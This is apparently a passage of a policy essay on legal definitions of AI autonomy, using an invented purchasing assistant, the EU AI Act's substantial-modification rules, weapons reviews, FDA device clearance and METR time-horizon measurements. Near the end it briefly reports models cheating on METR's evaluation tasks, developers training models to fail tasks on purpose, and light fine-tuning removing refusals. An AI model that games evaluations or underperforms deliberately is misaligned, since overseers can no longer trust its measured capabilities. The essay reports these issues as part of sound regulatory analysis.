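Comparing different kinds of approval can also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. They are willing to refuse, at least when they have something substantial to consider. The difference alone doesn't show that they neglect the smaller requests, because a user may reject a plan that contains no mistake but isn't what they wanted.

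The objection is a better argument against imposing heavier duties than against calling the system autonomous. If the clerk never checks the assistant's work and the assistant is nearly always right, the assistant is both autonomous and reliable. A legislature might reasonably impose few duties on the shop, but it would be relying on the software's quality rather than on the clerk.

The reliability required depends on the consequences of a mistake. Lavender was reportedly 90% accurate. At that rate, an officer who approved 100 recommendations without checking them would approve ten mistaken ones on average. A shop could find and correct ten mistaken refunds at the end of the month, but an army has to know beforehand whether its officers would catch the errors. It can test them with false recommendations only in an exercise, where they may have more time and know that nobody will die.

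## Which additions each definition misses: one system through six releases

The definitions in the preceding sections apply to weapons, cars, hiring tools and shop assistants. When two of them give different results, the cause may be the wording or the machine. If every kind of definition is applied to the same invented product, any difference must come from the wording.

An imaginary furniture maker buys an assistant for its purchasing department, and the provider extends it over six releases, numbered 0 to 5. The company receives 10,000 invoices a month. Most are small and together account for little of the money.

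| Size of invoice | Number a month | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | 8,000 | €150 | €1.2 million |
| €500 to €50,000 | 1,950 | €4,000 | €7.8 million |
| Over €50,000 | 50 | €200,000 | €10 million |
| All | 10,000 | €1,900 | €19 million |

The company also chooses a supplier about 400 times a month, and 380 of those orders are worth €50,000 or less.

For each function i, such as paying invoices, let aᵢ be the share of cases the assistant completes without a human decision.

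| Release | Summarising invoices | Paying | Choosing suppliers | Setting sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Summarises invoices | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1. Recommends payments | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Prepares payments that a clerk approves | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Pays sums under €500 alone | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Pays up to €50,000 alone and picks suppliers | 100% | 99.5% | 95% | 0% |
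| 5. Sets its own sub-tasks and runs for days | 100% | 99.5% | 95% | 100% |

Releases 0, 1 and 2 have identical shares, although the clerk's job changes a great deal. At release 0 the clerk reads a summary, decides what to pay and types it in, while at release 2 the clerk presses a button. The share for paying would stay at 0% even if the clerk approved everything without reading it, because aᵢ counts any approval as a human decision, as most legal definitions do.

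### The tests in symbols

Each kind of definition can now become a short condition:

- A function test applies if aᵢ > c for a function i on the law's list. The limit c is 10% in this example.
- A low floor applies if aᵢ > 0 for any function at all.
- A whole-system threshold applies if aᵢ > h for every function. Here h is 99%.
- A feature list applies if the system has all the listed features. If fⱼ is 1 when feature j is present and 0 when it is absent, the condition is f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ = 1.
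- A numbered scale applies if the system's level L is at least m.

A whole-system threshold depends only on the smallest share, so a company can stay below it by leaving people in charge of one function, however minor. Staying below a low floor would require leaving people in charge of every function, because the floor depends only on the largest share.

The EU AI Act's scope sets something close to a low floor for autonomy. It also requires the system to infer, which this assistant does because it uses a language model. The main test for the Act's high-risk tier doesn't include aᵢ, since it depends on whether the system's intended purpose is on a list.

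The assistant gains the four items on this example's feature list one at a time: using outside tools in release 2, acting without approval in release 3, remembering earlier work in release 4, and dividing a goal into sub-tasks in release 5. The scale is the five levels of Feng and colleagues, used here in an imaginary law that imposes some duties at level 4 and heavier ones at level 5. At release 2, the clerk is roughly what they call an "approver", which is level 4. From release 3, the company only observes the small payments, which puts that part of the work at level 5.

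| Test | Release at which it first applies | Do duties increase later? |
|---|---|---|
| Function test: committing money | 3 | No |
| Function test: selecting staff | Never | No |
| "Fully autonomous" threshold | Never | No |
| AI Act: scope | 0 | Only a duty to disclose that it is a machine, if it starts writing to suppliers' staff |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Never, if all suppliers are companies | No |
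| Feature list | 5 | No |
| Numbered scale | 2 | Once, at release 3 |

Release 4 makes the largest financial change. It lets the assistant make payments up to 100 times larger on its own and choose who receives them. Yet no test in the table first applies at release 4, and the only new duty it can bring is disclosure, which is minor. Different lists and limits would give different results, so the table is not a basis for ranking the real laws. It does show four ways a system can grow without triggering a definition or a heavier duty.

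### Growth outside the listed functions

A law that lists only staff selection never applies to the assistant, because the share for that function is 0% in all six releases. That is acceptable if the law is meant to protect job applicants, but not if the legislature expects it to cover autonomous software in general.

A list of functions that included choosing suppliers would first apply at release 4, when the share rises from 0% to 95%. If the company had used release 3 for a year by then, the assistant would already have paid 96,000 invoices, worth €14.4 million, without a human decision on any of them.

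The list also has to name the step that commits the company to paying. When the assistant places an order at release 4, the company normally owes the money once the goods arrive. If the law listed "executing payments", the provider could let the assistant place orders alone and leave the final transfer to a clerk. The share for paying would be 0%, even though by then the company would breach the contract if it refused to pay. "Committing money" is better wording because it includes placing the order.

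Legislatures can add functions to their lists, but only functions they have thought of. The AI Act provides for a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses, but the European Commission can add uses only within eight areas, none of which covers ordinary purchasing.

### Growth below a high threshold

At release 5 the assistant's four shares are 100%, 99.5%, 95% and 100%, an average of 98.6%. The system still fails the "fully autonomous" test and stays outside the law, because the threshold is 99% for every function. People choose 20 of the 400 suppliers, which leaves the assistant's share of that function at 95%.

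Lowering the threshold to 90% would bring release 5 under the definition, but the company could take it back out by having a manager write one in every eight sub-tasks. That would reduce the share to 87.5%, although the assistant would still pay the same invoices.

A function test can have the same weakness if its limit is a percentage. A payment company handles 10 million invoices a month, and its software pays 4% of them, or 400,000, without a human decision. A florist receives 20 invoices a month, and its software pays three of them, or 15%, also without a human decision.

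| | Invoices a month | Paid without a human decision | Share | Value at €150 each | Above the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | 10,000,000 | 400,000 | 4% | €60 million | No |
| Florist | 20 | 3 | 15% | €450 | Yes |

The law would cover the florist but not the payment company. Osmond and Jego similarly criticize existing definitions of agentic AI as both too broad and too narrow.

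A legislature could instead set a threshold for the number of cases, which is aᵢ multiplied by the total Nᵢ. A threshold of 1,000 unapproved payments a month would cover the payment company and the furniture maker but not the florist. But it would count a €5 payment the same as a €50,000 one, and would miss a company whose software made ten unapproved payments of €50,000 a month.

Counting money avoids this but changes when the test first applies. At release 3 the assistant pays 80% of the furniture maker's invoices but only 6.3% of the money (€1.2 million of €19 million). At release 4 it pays 47% of the money. A 10% limit would first apply at release 3 if the law counted invoices and at release 4 if it counted euros. If the law said only "10% of payments", a court would have to decide which to count.

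### Growth after entry that changes no duty

Once a test applies, it usually doesn't register further increases. Between releases 3 and 4, the amount the assistant pays on its own rises from €1.2 million to €9 million a month. The function test on committing money applies to both releases and imposes the same duties. The numbered scale also misses the increase, because the assistant had already reached the top level by making small payments.

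The AI Act covers the assistant from release 0, when it only summarises invoices. Whether the high-risk duties ever apply may depend on who the suppliers are. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, one of which is employment and access to self-employment. Several of the listed uses involve evaluating "natural persons", a term that includes sole traders and other self-employed people under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The assistant might therefore be high-risk if it picks between freelance furniture designers, but not if it picks between timber companies.

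The draft also gives a contrary example, in which a system that scores the credit of a small business's owner does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data, even when the business is not a separate legal entity. The furniture maker might rely on this example if its assistant compared designers only by price and delivery time, but a regulator might not extend reasoning about credit to the selection of freelancers.

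As with the CV tool, autonomy makes little difference to whether the assistant is classified as high-risk. If evaluating designers is not a high-risk use, the assistant could hire a hundred of them by itself and still fall outside the high-risk tier.

### Avoidance of one listed feature

The feature list applies only at release 5, when the assistant has all four features. The provider could avoid the list by having the software delete its stored notes every night. Each morning the assistant would read the company's ordinary supplier records and continue working. The list would not apply because the assistant would have only three of the four features, but it would still pay €9 million a month.

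Osmond and Jego fear a safe harbour for single agents. It would also cover this version, because it includes agents that work "without persistence", meaning that they keep nothing from one job to the next.

Four features can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The number that a list covers depends on how the drafter joins the items.

| Wording | Combinations covered | First release covered |
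|---|---|---|
| All four features | 1 | 5 |
| At least three | 5 | 4 |
| At least two | 11 | 3 |
| Any one | 15 | 2 |

With "at least three", the provider could no longer escape the definition by removing only memory from release 5, and would have to remove two features. But some combinations are more common than others. Much ordinary software uses outside tools, so a list that required only one feature could cover thousands of programs that nobody meant to regulate.

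### What wider tests cost

Lower limits and longer lists close some of these gaps, but they also cover harmless systems. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the law should cover. Schuett bases both criteria on general legal principles: EU law must be proportionate, so it may not go further than its objective requires, and a law that misses its targets is not effective.

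Some invented numbers make the trade-off concrete. Suppose 1,000 companies use purchasing software, and 50 of those systems could cause serious losses.

| Test | Systems covered | Harmless systems covered | Risky systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low floor | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| Function test: committing money | 120 | 75 | 5 |
| Whole-system threshold | 2 | 0 | 48 |

If covering a harmless system costs x, missing a risky one costs y, and compliance prevents the losses from risky systems, then the low floor costs 950x, the function test 75x + 5y, and the threshold 48y. The function test costs the least when y is between about 1.7 and 175 times x. The threshold costs the least below that range, and the low floor costs the least above it.

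The value of x depends on the duties that come with being covered. If they amount to very little, as they do for most systems under the AI Act, x is close to zero and a low floor does little harm. But it also does little to improve safety, because the systems it brings into scope face few or no duties. In a later revision of the same paper, Schuett called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell", since its substance came from the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk uses. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so it relies more on the lists of uses and products.

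A definition that covers very simple systems causes problems when every covered system faces a real duty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* considers laws that would make social media bots identify themselves. A definition based purely on automation would include scheduled posts, holiday auto-replies and the dictation software that some disabled people use to write. *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (Kominers, 2019) describes a similar problem with an American computer-crime law. Its drafters in the 1980s did not foresee how widespread computers would become, and many refrigerators now technically count as "federal interest computers".

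Schuett proposes defining the risk instead of AI, by combining a system's technique, use and capabilities. A capability alone is too broad, because industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects but pose very different dangers. Schuett also compares an assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things, and suggests that only the second may call for consumer protection. The furniture maker's assistant resembles the first at release 0 and the second by release 4.

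Requiring several elements together makes a definition narrower, but it has the same weakness as the feature list, because a provider can avoid the definition by removing any one element. Avoidance is harder when the product needs every element to work. A provider can still sell a payment assistant after removing its memory, but not after removing its ability to make payments. A law covering software that commits a company's money without approval would therefore be harder to avoid than one covering software that plans, remembers and coordinates other agents.

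In *You Might Be a Robot*, the law professors Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They expect even careful definitions to be too broad, too narrow or soon out of date. Their main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", which means writing rules about conduct instead of deciding what counts as a robot. For cars, they want "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" (quoted in Schuett).

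The US Congress did something similar with ticket touts in 2016, without trying to define the bots that buy up concert tickets within seconds. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (Evans and Rosenfeld, 2016) explains that the law prohibits getting around a website's security measures to acquire tickets. The law also restricts reselling by anyone who knew, or should have known, how the tickets were obtained. An official can enforce both rules without measuring how autonomous the software was.

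A comparable rule for purchasing might forbid a company to pay more than €10,000 to a new bank account before confirming the account with the supplier. The rule would apply equally to the clerk at release 0 and the assistant at release 4. The company could not escape it in any of the four ways, because the rule does not refer to any share, level or feature of the software.

The function test on committing money already fits part of this advice, since it is based on an act. So is the ICRC's test, which is based on selecting targets and applying force to them. But both tests use the act to classify a machine, which then falls under special rules. Casey and Lemley would prefer to regulate the act directly wherever possible. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they would have courts decide case by case, or have regulators write short-lived definitions that are easy to replace.

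Schuett objects that leaving the definition to courts only changes who has to solve the problem. The furniture maker would also have to install release 4 without knowing how a judge would later classify it. Schuett, who comes from a civil-law country, accepts that the disagreement partly reflects legal tradition, because lawyers in common-law countries are more used to courts developing definitions. A regulator's definition would give the company an answer in advance, and the regulator could lower a €50,000 limit faster than a legislature could.

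Lawmakers must know which conduct is harmful before they can write rules against it. Congress could write such rules for ticket touts because it knew how they got their tickets. Perhaps nobody yet knows what a purchasing assistant that runs for days will do wrong, and a regulator that wanted to inspect such assistants before they caused a loss would still need a definition to identify them.

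## Rules that apply when a system changes

The purchasing assistant's largest financial change came at release 4, but none of the tests in the previous section began to apply at that release. A legislature can also write a rule that requires officials to compare two versions of a system, whatever its category. Such a rule needs a trigger (the size or kind of change that requires a review) and a baseline (the older version that officials compare with the new one).

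### Three baselines for one spending limit

Suppose a law requires a review whenever a company raises an agent's spending limit by more than 25%. The furniture maker's assistant may pay up to €500 without approval, and the company raises that limit ten times, by 20% each time.

| Rise | New limit | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last reviewed version | Compared with the original |
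|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €600 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | €720 | 20% | 44%: review | 44%: review |
| 3 | €864 | 20% | 20% | 73%: review |
| 4 | €1,037 | 20% | 44%: review | 107%: review |
| 10 | €3,096 | 20% | 44%: review | 519%: review |

If officials compare each version with the previous one, they never review the assistant, although ten 20% rises increase its limit 6.2-fold. If they compare each version with the last one they reviewed, they review every second rise, five in all. Comparing each version with the original leads to too many reviews. Once the limit is more than 25% above €500, every later rise needs a review, even a rise of one euro.

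If each change is measured against the last reviewed version, a company can delay a review by taking smaller steps but cannot avoid it. If each step raises the limit by a fraction g and the trigger is T, the review happens at the first step n where (1 + g)ⁿ > 1 + T. For a 25% trigger, that is the fifth rise of 5% or the twenty-third rise of 1%.

The trigger can still miss growth that is spread over several settings. If the company raises both the limit per payment and the number of payments allowed per day by 20%, the assistant can spend 44% more each day, even though neither increase exceeds 25%. The law would also have to name the kinds of change that can't be expressed as a percentage, such as letting the assistant choose suppliers for the first time.

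### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has a rule of this kind for high-risk systems. Before release, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
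- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The Digital Omnibus did not change this definition, as the amended text from Osborne Clarke shows. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The provider may not have to repeat every test, because the EU's general guide to product rules does not require new tests of parts that the change does not affect.

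The imaginary CV tool stayed in the high-risk tier when it went from ranking applicants to rejecting them, but the rule on modifications can still apply to that change. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and the provider had assessed a tool whose ranking a recruiter would read. Removing the recruiter from most decisions also affects the requirement for human oversight. Unless the provider had planned the change, the tool would probably need a new assessment.

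Other cases are less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, imagines a retailer that uses a high-risk tool to screen applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might then:

- use the tool for all its vacancies;
- retrain it every so often on the latest twelve months of applications;
- change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu;
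- receive an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying model with a newer one.

Each of these changes could affect whom the tool favours. A change made through the settings menu is the hardest case for an inspector because the code and training data stay the same. CERRE proposes that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU officials already do for software in medical devices. It also distinguishes four layers where a change can alter a system's risks: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Added tools belong to the surrounding system, and new arrangements for human oversight belong to the organisation. All three sources of autonomy creep could therefore count in principle, although a provider will rarely know that a customer's staff have started checking less.

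The Act is only partly clear about the baseline against which a change is judged. A change to the intended purpose is compared with the purpose the provider assessed, so small shifts add up. For compliance, the definition refers to "a change", which a provider could take as permission to judge each update separately. As a possible remedy, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether several small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It adds that the Commission should weigh this against the extra work for companies, and warns against reading the definition so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the members that gave CERRE's series support or input, have an obvious interest in the warning but less in the periodic check.

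Even a perfect baseline would not help when the risk comes from several systems together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. The score determines how cautiously a second program advises on anaesthetic and how quickly a third raises an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first program retrains it on more patients, within a plan the provider had already assessed, and the program becomes more accurate for elderly people. The other two programs now receive scores that mean something slightly different from the ones used to test them. The alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm software and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

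The rule's main limitation is that it covers growth only in systems that are already high-risk. The purchasing assistant's spending cap could rise from €500 to €50,000 without counting as a substantial modification, because the assistant has no conformity assessment to compare the change against.

### Changes planned in advance

Some AI systems continue to learn after release, and their providers could not repeat an assessment every time the system adjusted itself. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to such a system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might let a tool adjust its scores in response to recruiters' corrections, within stated limits on accuracy and bias. A change beyond those limits could be a substantial modification.

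For systems that do not learn in use, the words "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) have a similar effect. Providers can therefore pay more for a broad first assessment so that fewer later updates need a new one. For example, the CV tool's provider could include automatic rejection in the plan for version 4 and switch it on a year later without a new assessment, as long as it had shown beforehand that the tool would meet the requirements in that mode.

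The protection this gives depends on who checks the plan. For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves and also decide whether a later change is substantial. The rules are stricter where an independent body has certified the system. The provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The body therefore also sees small changes and can notice when they add up.

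Agents make the idea of a planned change harder to apply. If an agent saves notes on past jobs and acts on them later, its behaviour can drift without an update. Nannini and colleagues identify distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification as one of the main problems for providers of agents. They found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, their use of tools or behaviour that changes during use. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June 2026.

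### When a customer makes the change

The company that changes a system is often not the one that built it. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

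The furniture maker could do the last of these without writing any code, by telling its purchasing assistant to judge the creditworthiness of self-employed customers who want to pay in instalments. That purpose is on the high-risk list, so the furniture maker would become the provider and need a conformity assessment. The original provider would have to give it information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

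The Act does not appear to require the furniture maker to tell the original provider about the change. A provider that sells online access to its software may have thousands of customers and know little about how any of them uses it.

Article 25 works best when someone makes a decision that an inspector can date. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some start asking it to compare candidates systematically. No manager has chosen to use the assistant for recruitment, and no earlier assessment exists to compare the new use with. An agent could also enter a high-risk area by itself while pursuing a broader goal. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to that case because the purpose would come from the agent's behaviour rather than from anyone's choice.

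### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will be in use before the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 111(2), the Act will cover most of them only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. The Omnibus postponed that date to December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change, and the bans apply to both old and new systems.

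According to *Recital 177* in the Commission's edition, "significant change" means the same in substance as substantial modification. The recital mentions changes in design or intended purpose, while the article mentions only design. A provider might therefore argue that selling an old tool for a new purpose is not a significant change.

The borrowed idea of substantial modification is also difficult to apply to an old system, which has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. There is no assessment in which the provider could have planned for a change, and it is hard to decide whether an update affects compliance with requirements the system never had to meet. Officials will probably have to compare the updated system with the version on sale when the rules began to apply.

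Article 111 also gives companies a reason to leave old software unchanged. If the CV tool's provider releases version 4 in November 2027, that version can keep ranking applicants for private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Adding automatic rejection later would probably end that exemption, but a thorough redesign that made the ranking fairer might also end it.

### A third of the original computing power

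The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by training it further on their own data. As a rough criterion, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

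Suppose training a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could use up to 10²⁵ operations of its own before it passed the threshold, the same amount the Act sets for presuming systemic risk. Further training on a few million company documents might take 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.01% of the original. Between releases 3 and 4, the furniture maker's provider raised a spending limit and gave the assistant access to a list of suppliers, neither of which took any training.

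| Change | Training computation, as a share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on company documents | 0.01% | No |
| Access to the bank account | 0% | No |
| Spending limit raised from €500 to €50,000 | 0% | No |
| Approval step removed | 0% | No |

The guideline is about models, so it was not meant to detect changes to the system around a model. Even for models, computing power is a loose measure of how much behaviour changes, since a small amount of training can remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has explored measuring the change in behaviour directly, as part of a broader assessment of when a modified model should count as a new one. This could detect an important change to the model that takes little computing power, but it would miss a new bank connection unless the testers included it in the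 test.

### Reviewing weapons after modification

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, does not define "new". In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC counted as new existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that change after passing a review. Governments are still comparing their methods for reviewing autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third expert meeting on the subject, which the Australian government convened in Geneva.

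In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) wrote that states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on an existing autonomous weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, or on its expected effects. This would apply to upgrades that don't change how the definitions classify a weapon, such as a camera that changes how a Harpy identifies its targets.

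The imaginary drone's last upgrade would need a review for a different reason. If release 4 is not yet an autonomous weapon, because an operator approves each strike, the rule on modifying existing autonomous weapons does not apply to upgrading it. Release 5 is then a newly developed autonomous weapon, and a separate paragraph of the draft recommends a legal review for those. One of the two paragraphs therefore covers release 5 whether or not release 4 counts as autonomous. Neither covers moving an unmodified drone from the desert to a town, which the draft addresses through limits on targets, area and duration.

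Some weapons could also modify themselves. Under the draft, states would ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Like the rest of that list, this is a recommendation. The draft sets no baseline for judging whether a change is significant, so a reviewer who looked only at the latest update to a target library might consider it minor, even if ten such updates together made a significant change.

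The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its first operational tests. This includes regression tests, which check that new software has not broken safety features that used to work. If a change creates a new operating state, the testers have to examine how the weapon behaves in it. Removing the drone's approval step would create such a state, even if a programmer had changed only one line of code. These tests can establish whether the weapon works as its designers intended, but the legal review has to address whether its use would be lawful.

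### Medical devices and the chain of comparisons

American regulators have decades of experience with products that change in small steps. Most medical devices that need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including nearly all those with AI, get it through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the "predicate". It must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

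The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) deals with the baseline problem. A manufacturer may make many small changes without applying, but each time it has to compare the device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, so changes since then count together. In the spending-limit example, this rule leads to a review at the second rise.

Clearance raises the same problem across successive devices. The FDA asks whether the new device is equivalent to its predicate, which another manufacturer may have compared with an earlier predicate, and so on. Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up to a large one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through 95 other devices. The manufacturer withdrew the hip from the market in 2010 because it failed too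 often.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traces the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices had a direct predicate without AI. In some chains of radiology and blood-testing devices, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology, so a program that performs one task on a scan could help to clear a program that performs another.

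This is good evidence of drift but weaker evidence of harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. However, many of the devices were new, and a misread scan can be hard to trace to software.

The same thing could happen to the spending limit. An official who asked only whether each new limit was reasonably close to the last approved one might approve all five requests, and the limit would reach €3,096 even though every increase had been reviewed. Comparing a system with its last reviewed version is therefore a good way to decide when to review it, but not whether to approve it. The AI Act avoids this particular mistake because a new conformity assessment tests the system against fixed requirements, not against its predecessor.

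### Change plans and urgent fixes

A rule that requires frequent reviews can make a product less safe. Suppose criminals discover that the purchasing assistant pays invoices from an address that differs from a real supplier's by one letter. The provider could correct this in a day, but if it had to wait for a review, the assistant would keep paying the criminals until the review was finished. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. Providers might also save up corrections and submit them together, leaving customers with faulty software for longer.

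In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, and can later make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve;
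3. an assessment of its benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

A company whose software looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanner models. The plan would set out which data the company will use and how many bleeds the retrained version must find. The company can release the new version to hospitals only if it passes, but it can then do so at once because the review took place earlier, when nobody was waiting for a fix.

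Congress also requires any other manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, before any of the planned changes. Changes made under a plan therefore cannot add steps to the chain of predicates unnoticed.

The purchasing assistant's provider could write a similar plan. It might allow the provider to retrain the fraud detector whenever the new version catches at least as many false invoices as the old one in a fixed test, and to raise the spending limit once, to €600, after 10,000 payments with fewer than 20 errors. Any other change that let the assistant spend more would need a review. A plan that allowed "improvements to payment functions" would not limit changes, because it would cover every release.

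Plans work only for foreseen changes, but many urgent fixes address weaknesses that nobody expected. The FDA's guidance on software changes generally requires no new application for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. A law on autonomy could similarly let a provider lower a limit, disconnect a tool or restore an approval step immediately and report it afterwards. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not distinguish such changes from others, and CERRE points out that it can even cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk tier.

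The exception to the review would have to exclude updates that both correct a fault and expand what the system may do. If a provider combined the correction for false invoices with a higher spending limit, it would have to wait for the review before releasing either, so it would have good reason to release the correction separately.

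## Measuring autonomy and attaching duties to it

A law whose duties grow with autonomy needs a quantity that officials can measure, someone with enough access to measure it, and a power to reclassify a system when the result changes. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the model, the product a developer builds around it, and the deployment, which includes the customer's settings. These can change separately, so it matters which one the law measures. At release 4, for example, the provider raised the purchasing assistant's spending limit a hundredfold without changing the model.

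### How long a task the model can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
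2. METR connects the model to a program that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task.
3. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

If t is the time a task takes a person, h the time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ). At t = h this is one half. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1, the chance is at least 80% only for tasks of 10 hours or less, and at least 99% only for tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A company that lets software pay its invoices would care more about the 99% figure, but METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

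In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

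These numbers are too uncertain for legal thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if a law had tiers starting at 8 and 40 hours, the model could have belonged in either tier or in neither. The numbers are uncertain partly because few people have completed the longest tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but had measured human times for only five of them. Most human times in the November update are also estimates.

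Equal multiples of the time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A legislature that set its tiers at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours would therefore space them very unevenly in terms of ability.

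The result also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of real research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. METR's own tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses, but a difference that large would still put the same model in different tiers.

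A more basic problem for regulators is that the time horizon does not measure autonomy as AI laws use the word. METR explains that the metric measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act alone. With the same model, the purchasing assistant would have the same horizon whether a clerk approved every payment or it ran unsupervised for days.

A developer that wanted a low score could give the model poor tools, limit its computing budget or train it to fail certain tasks. METR tries different setups before the main test, which helps against the first two. Models can also raise the score by cheating. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

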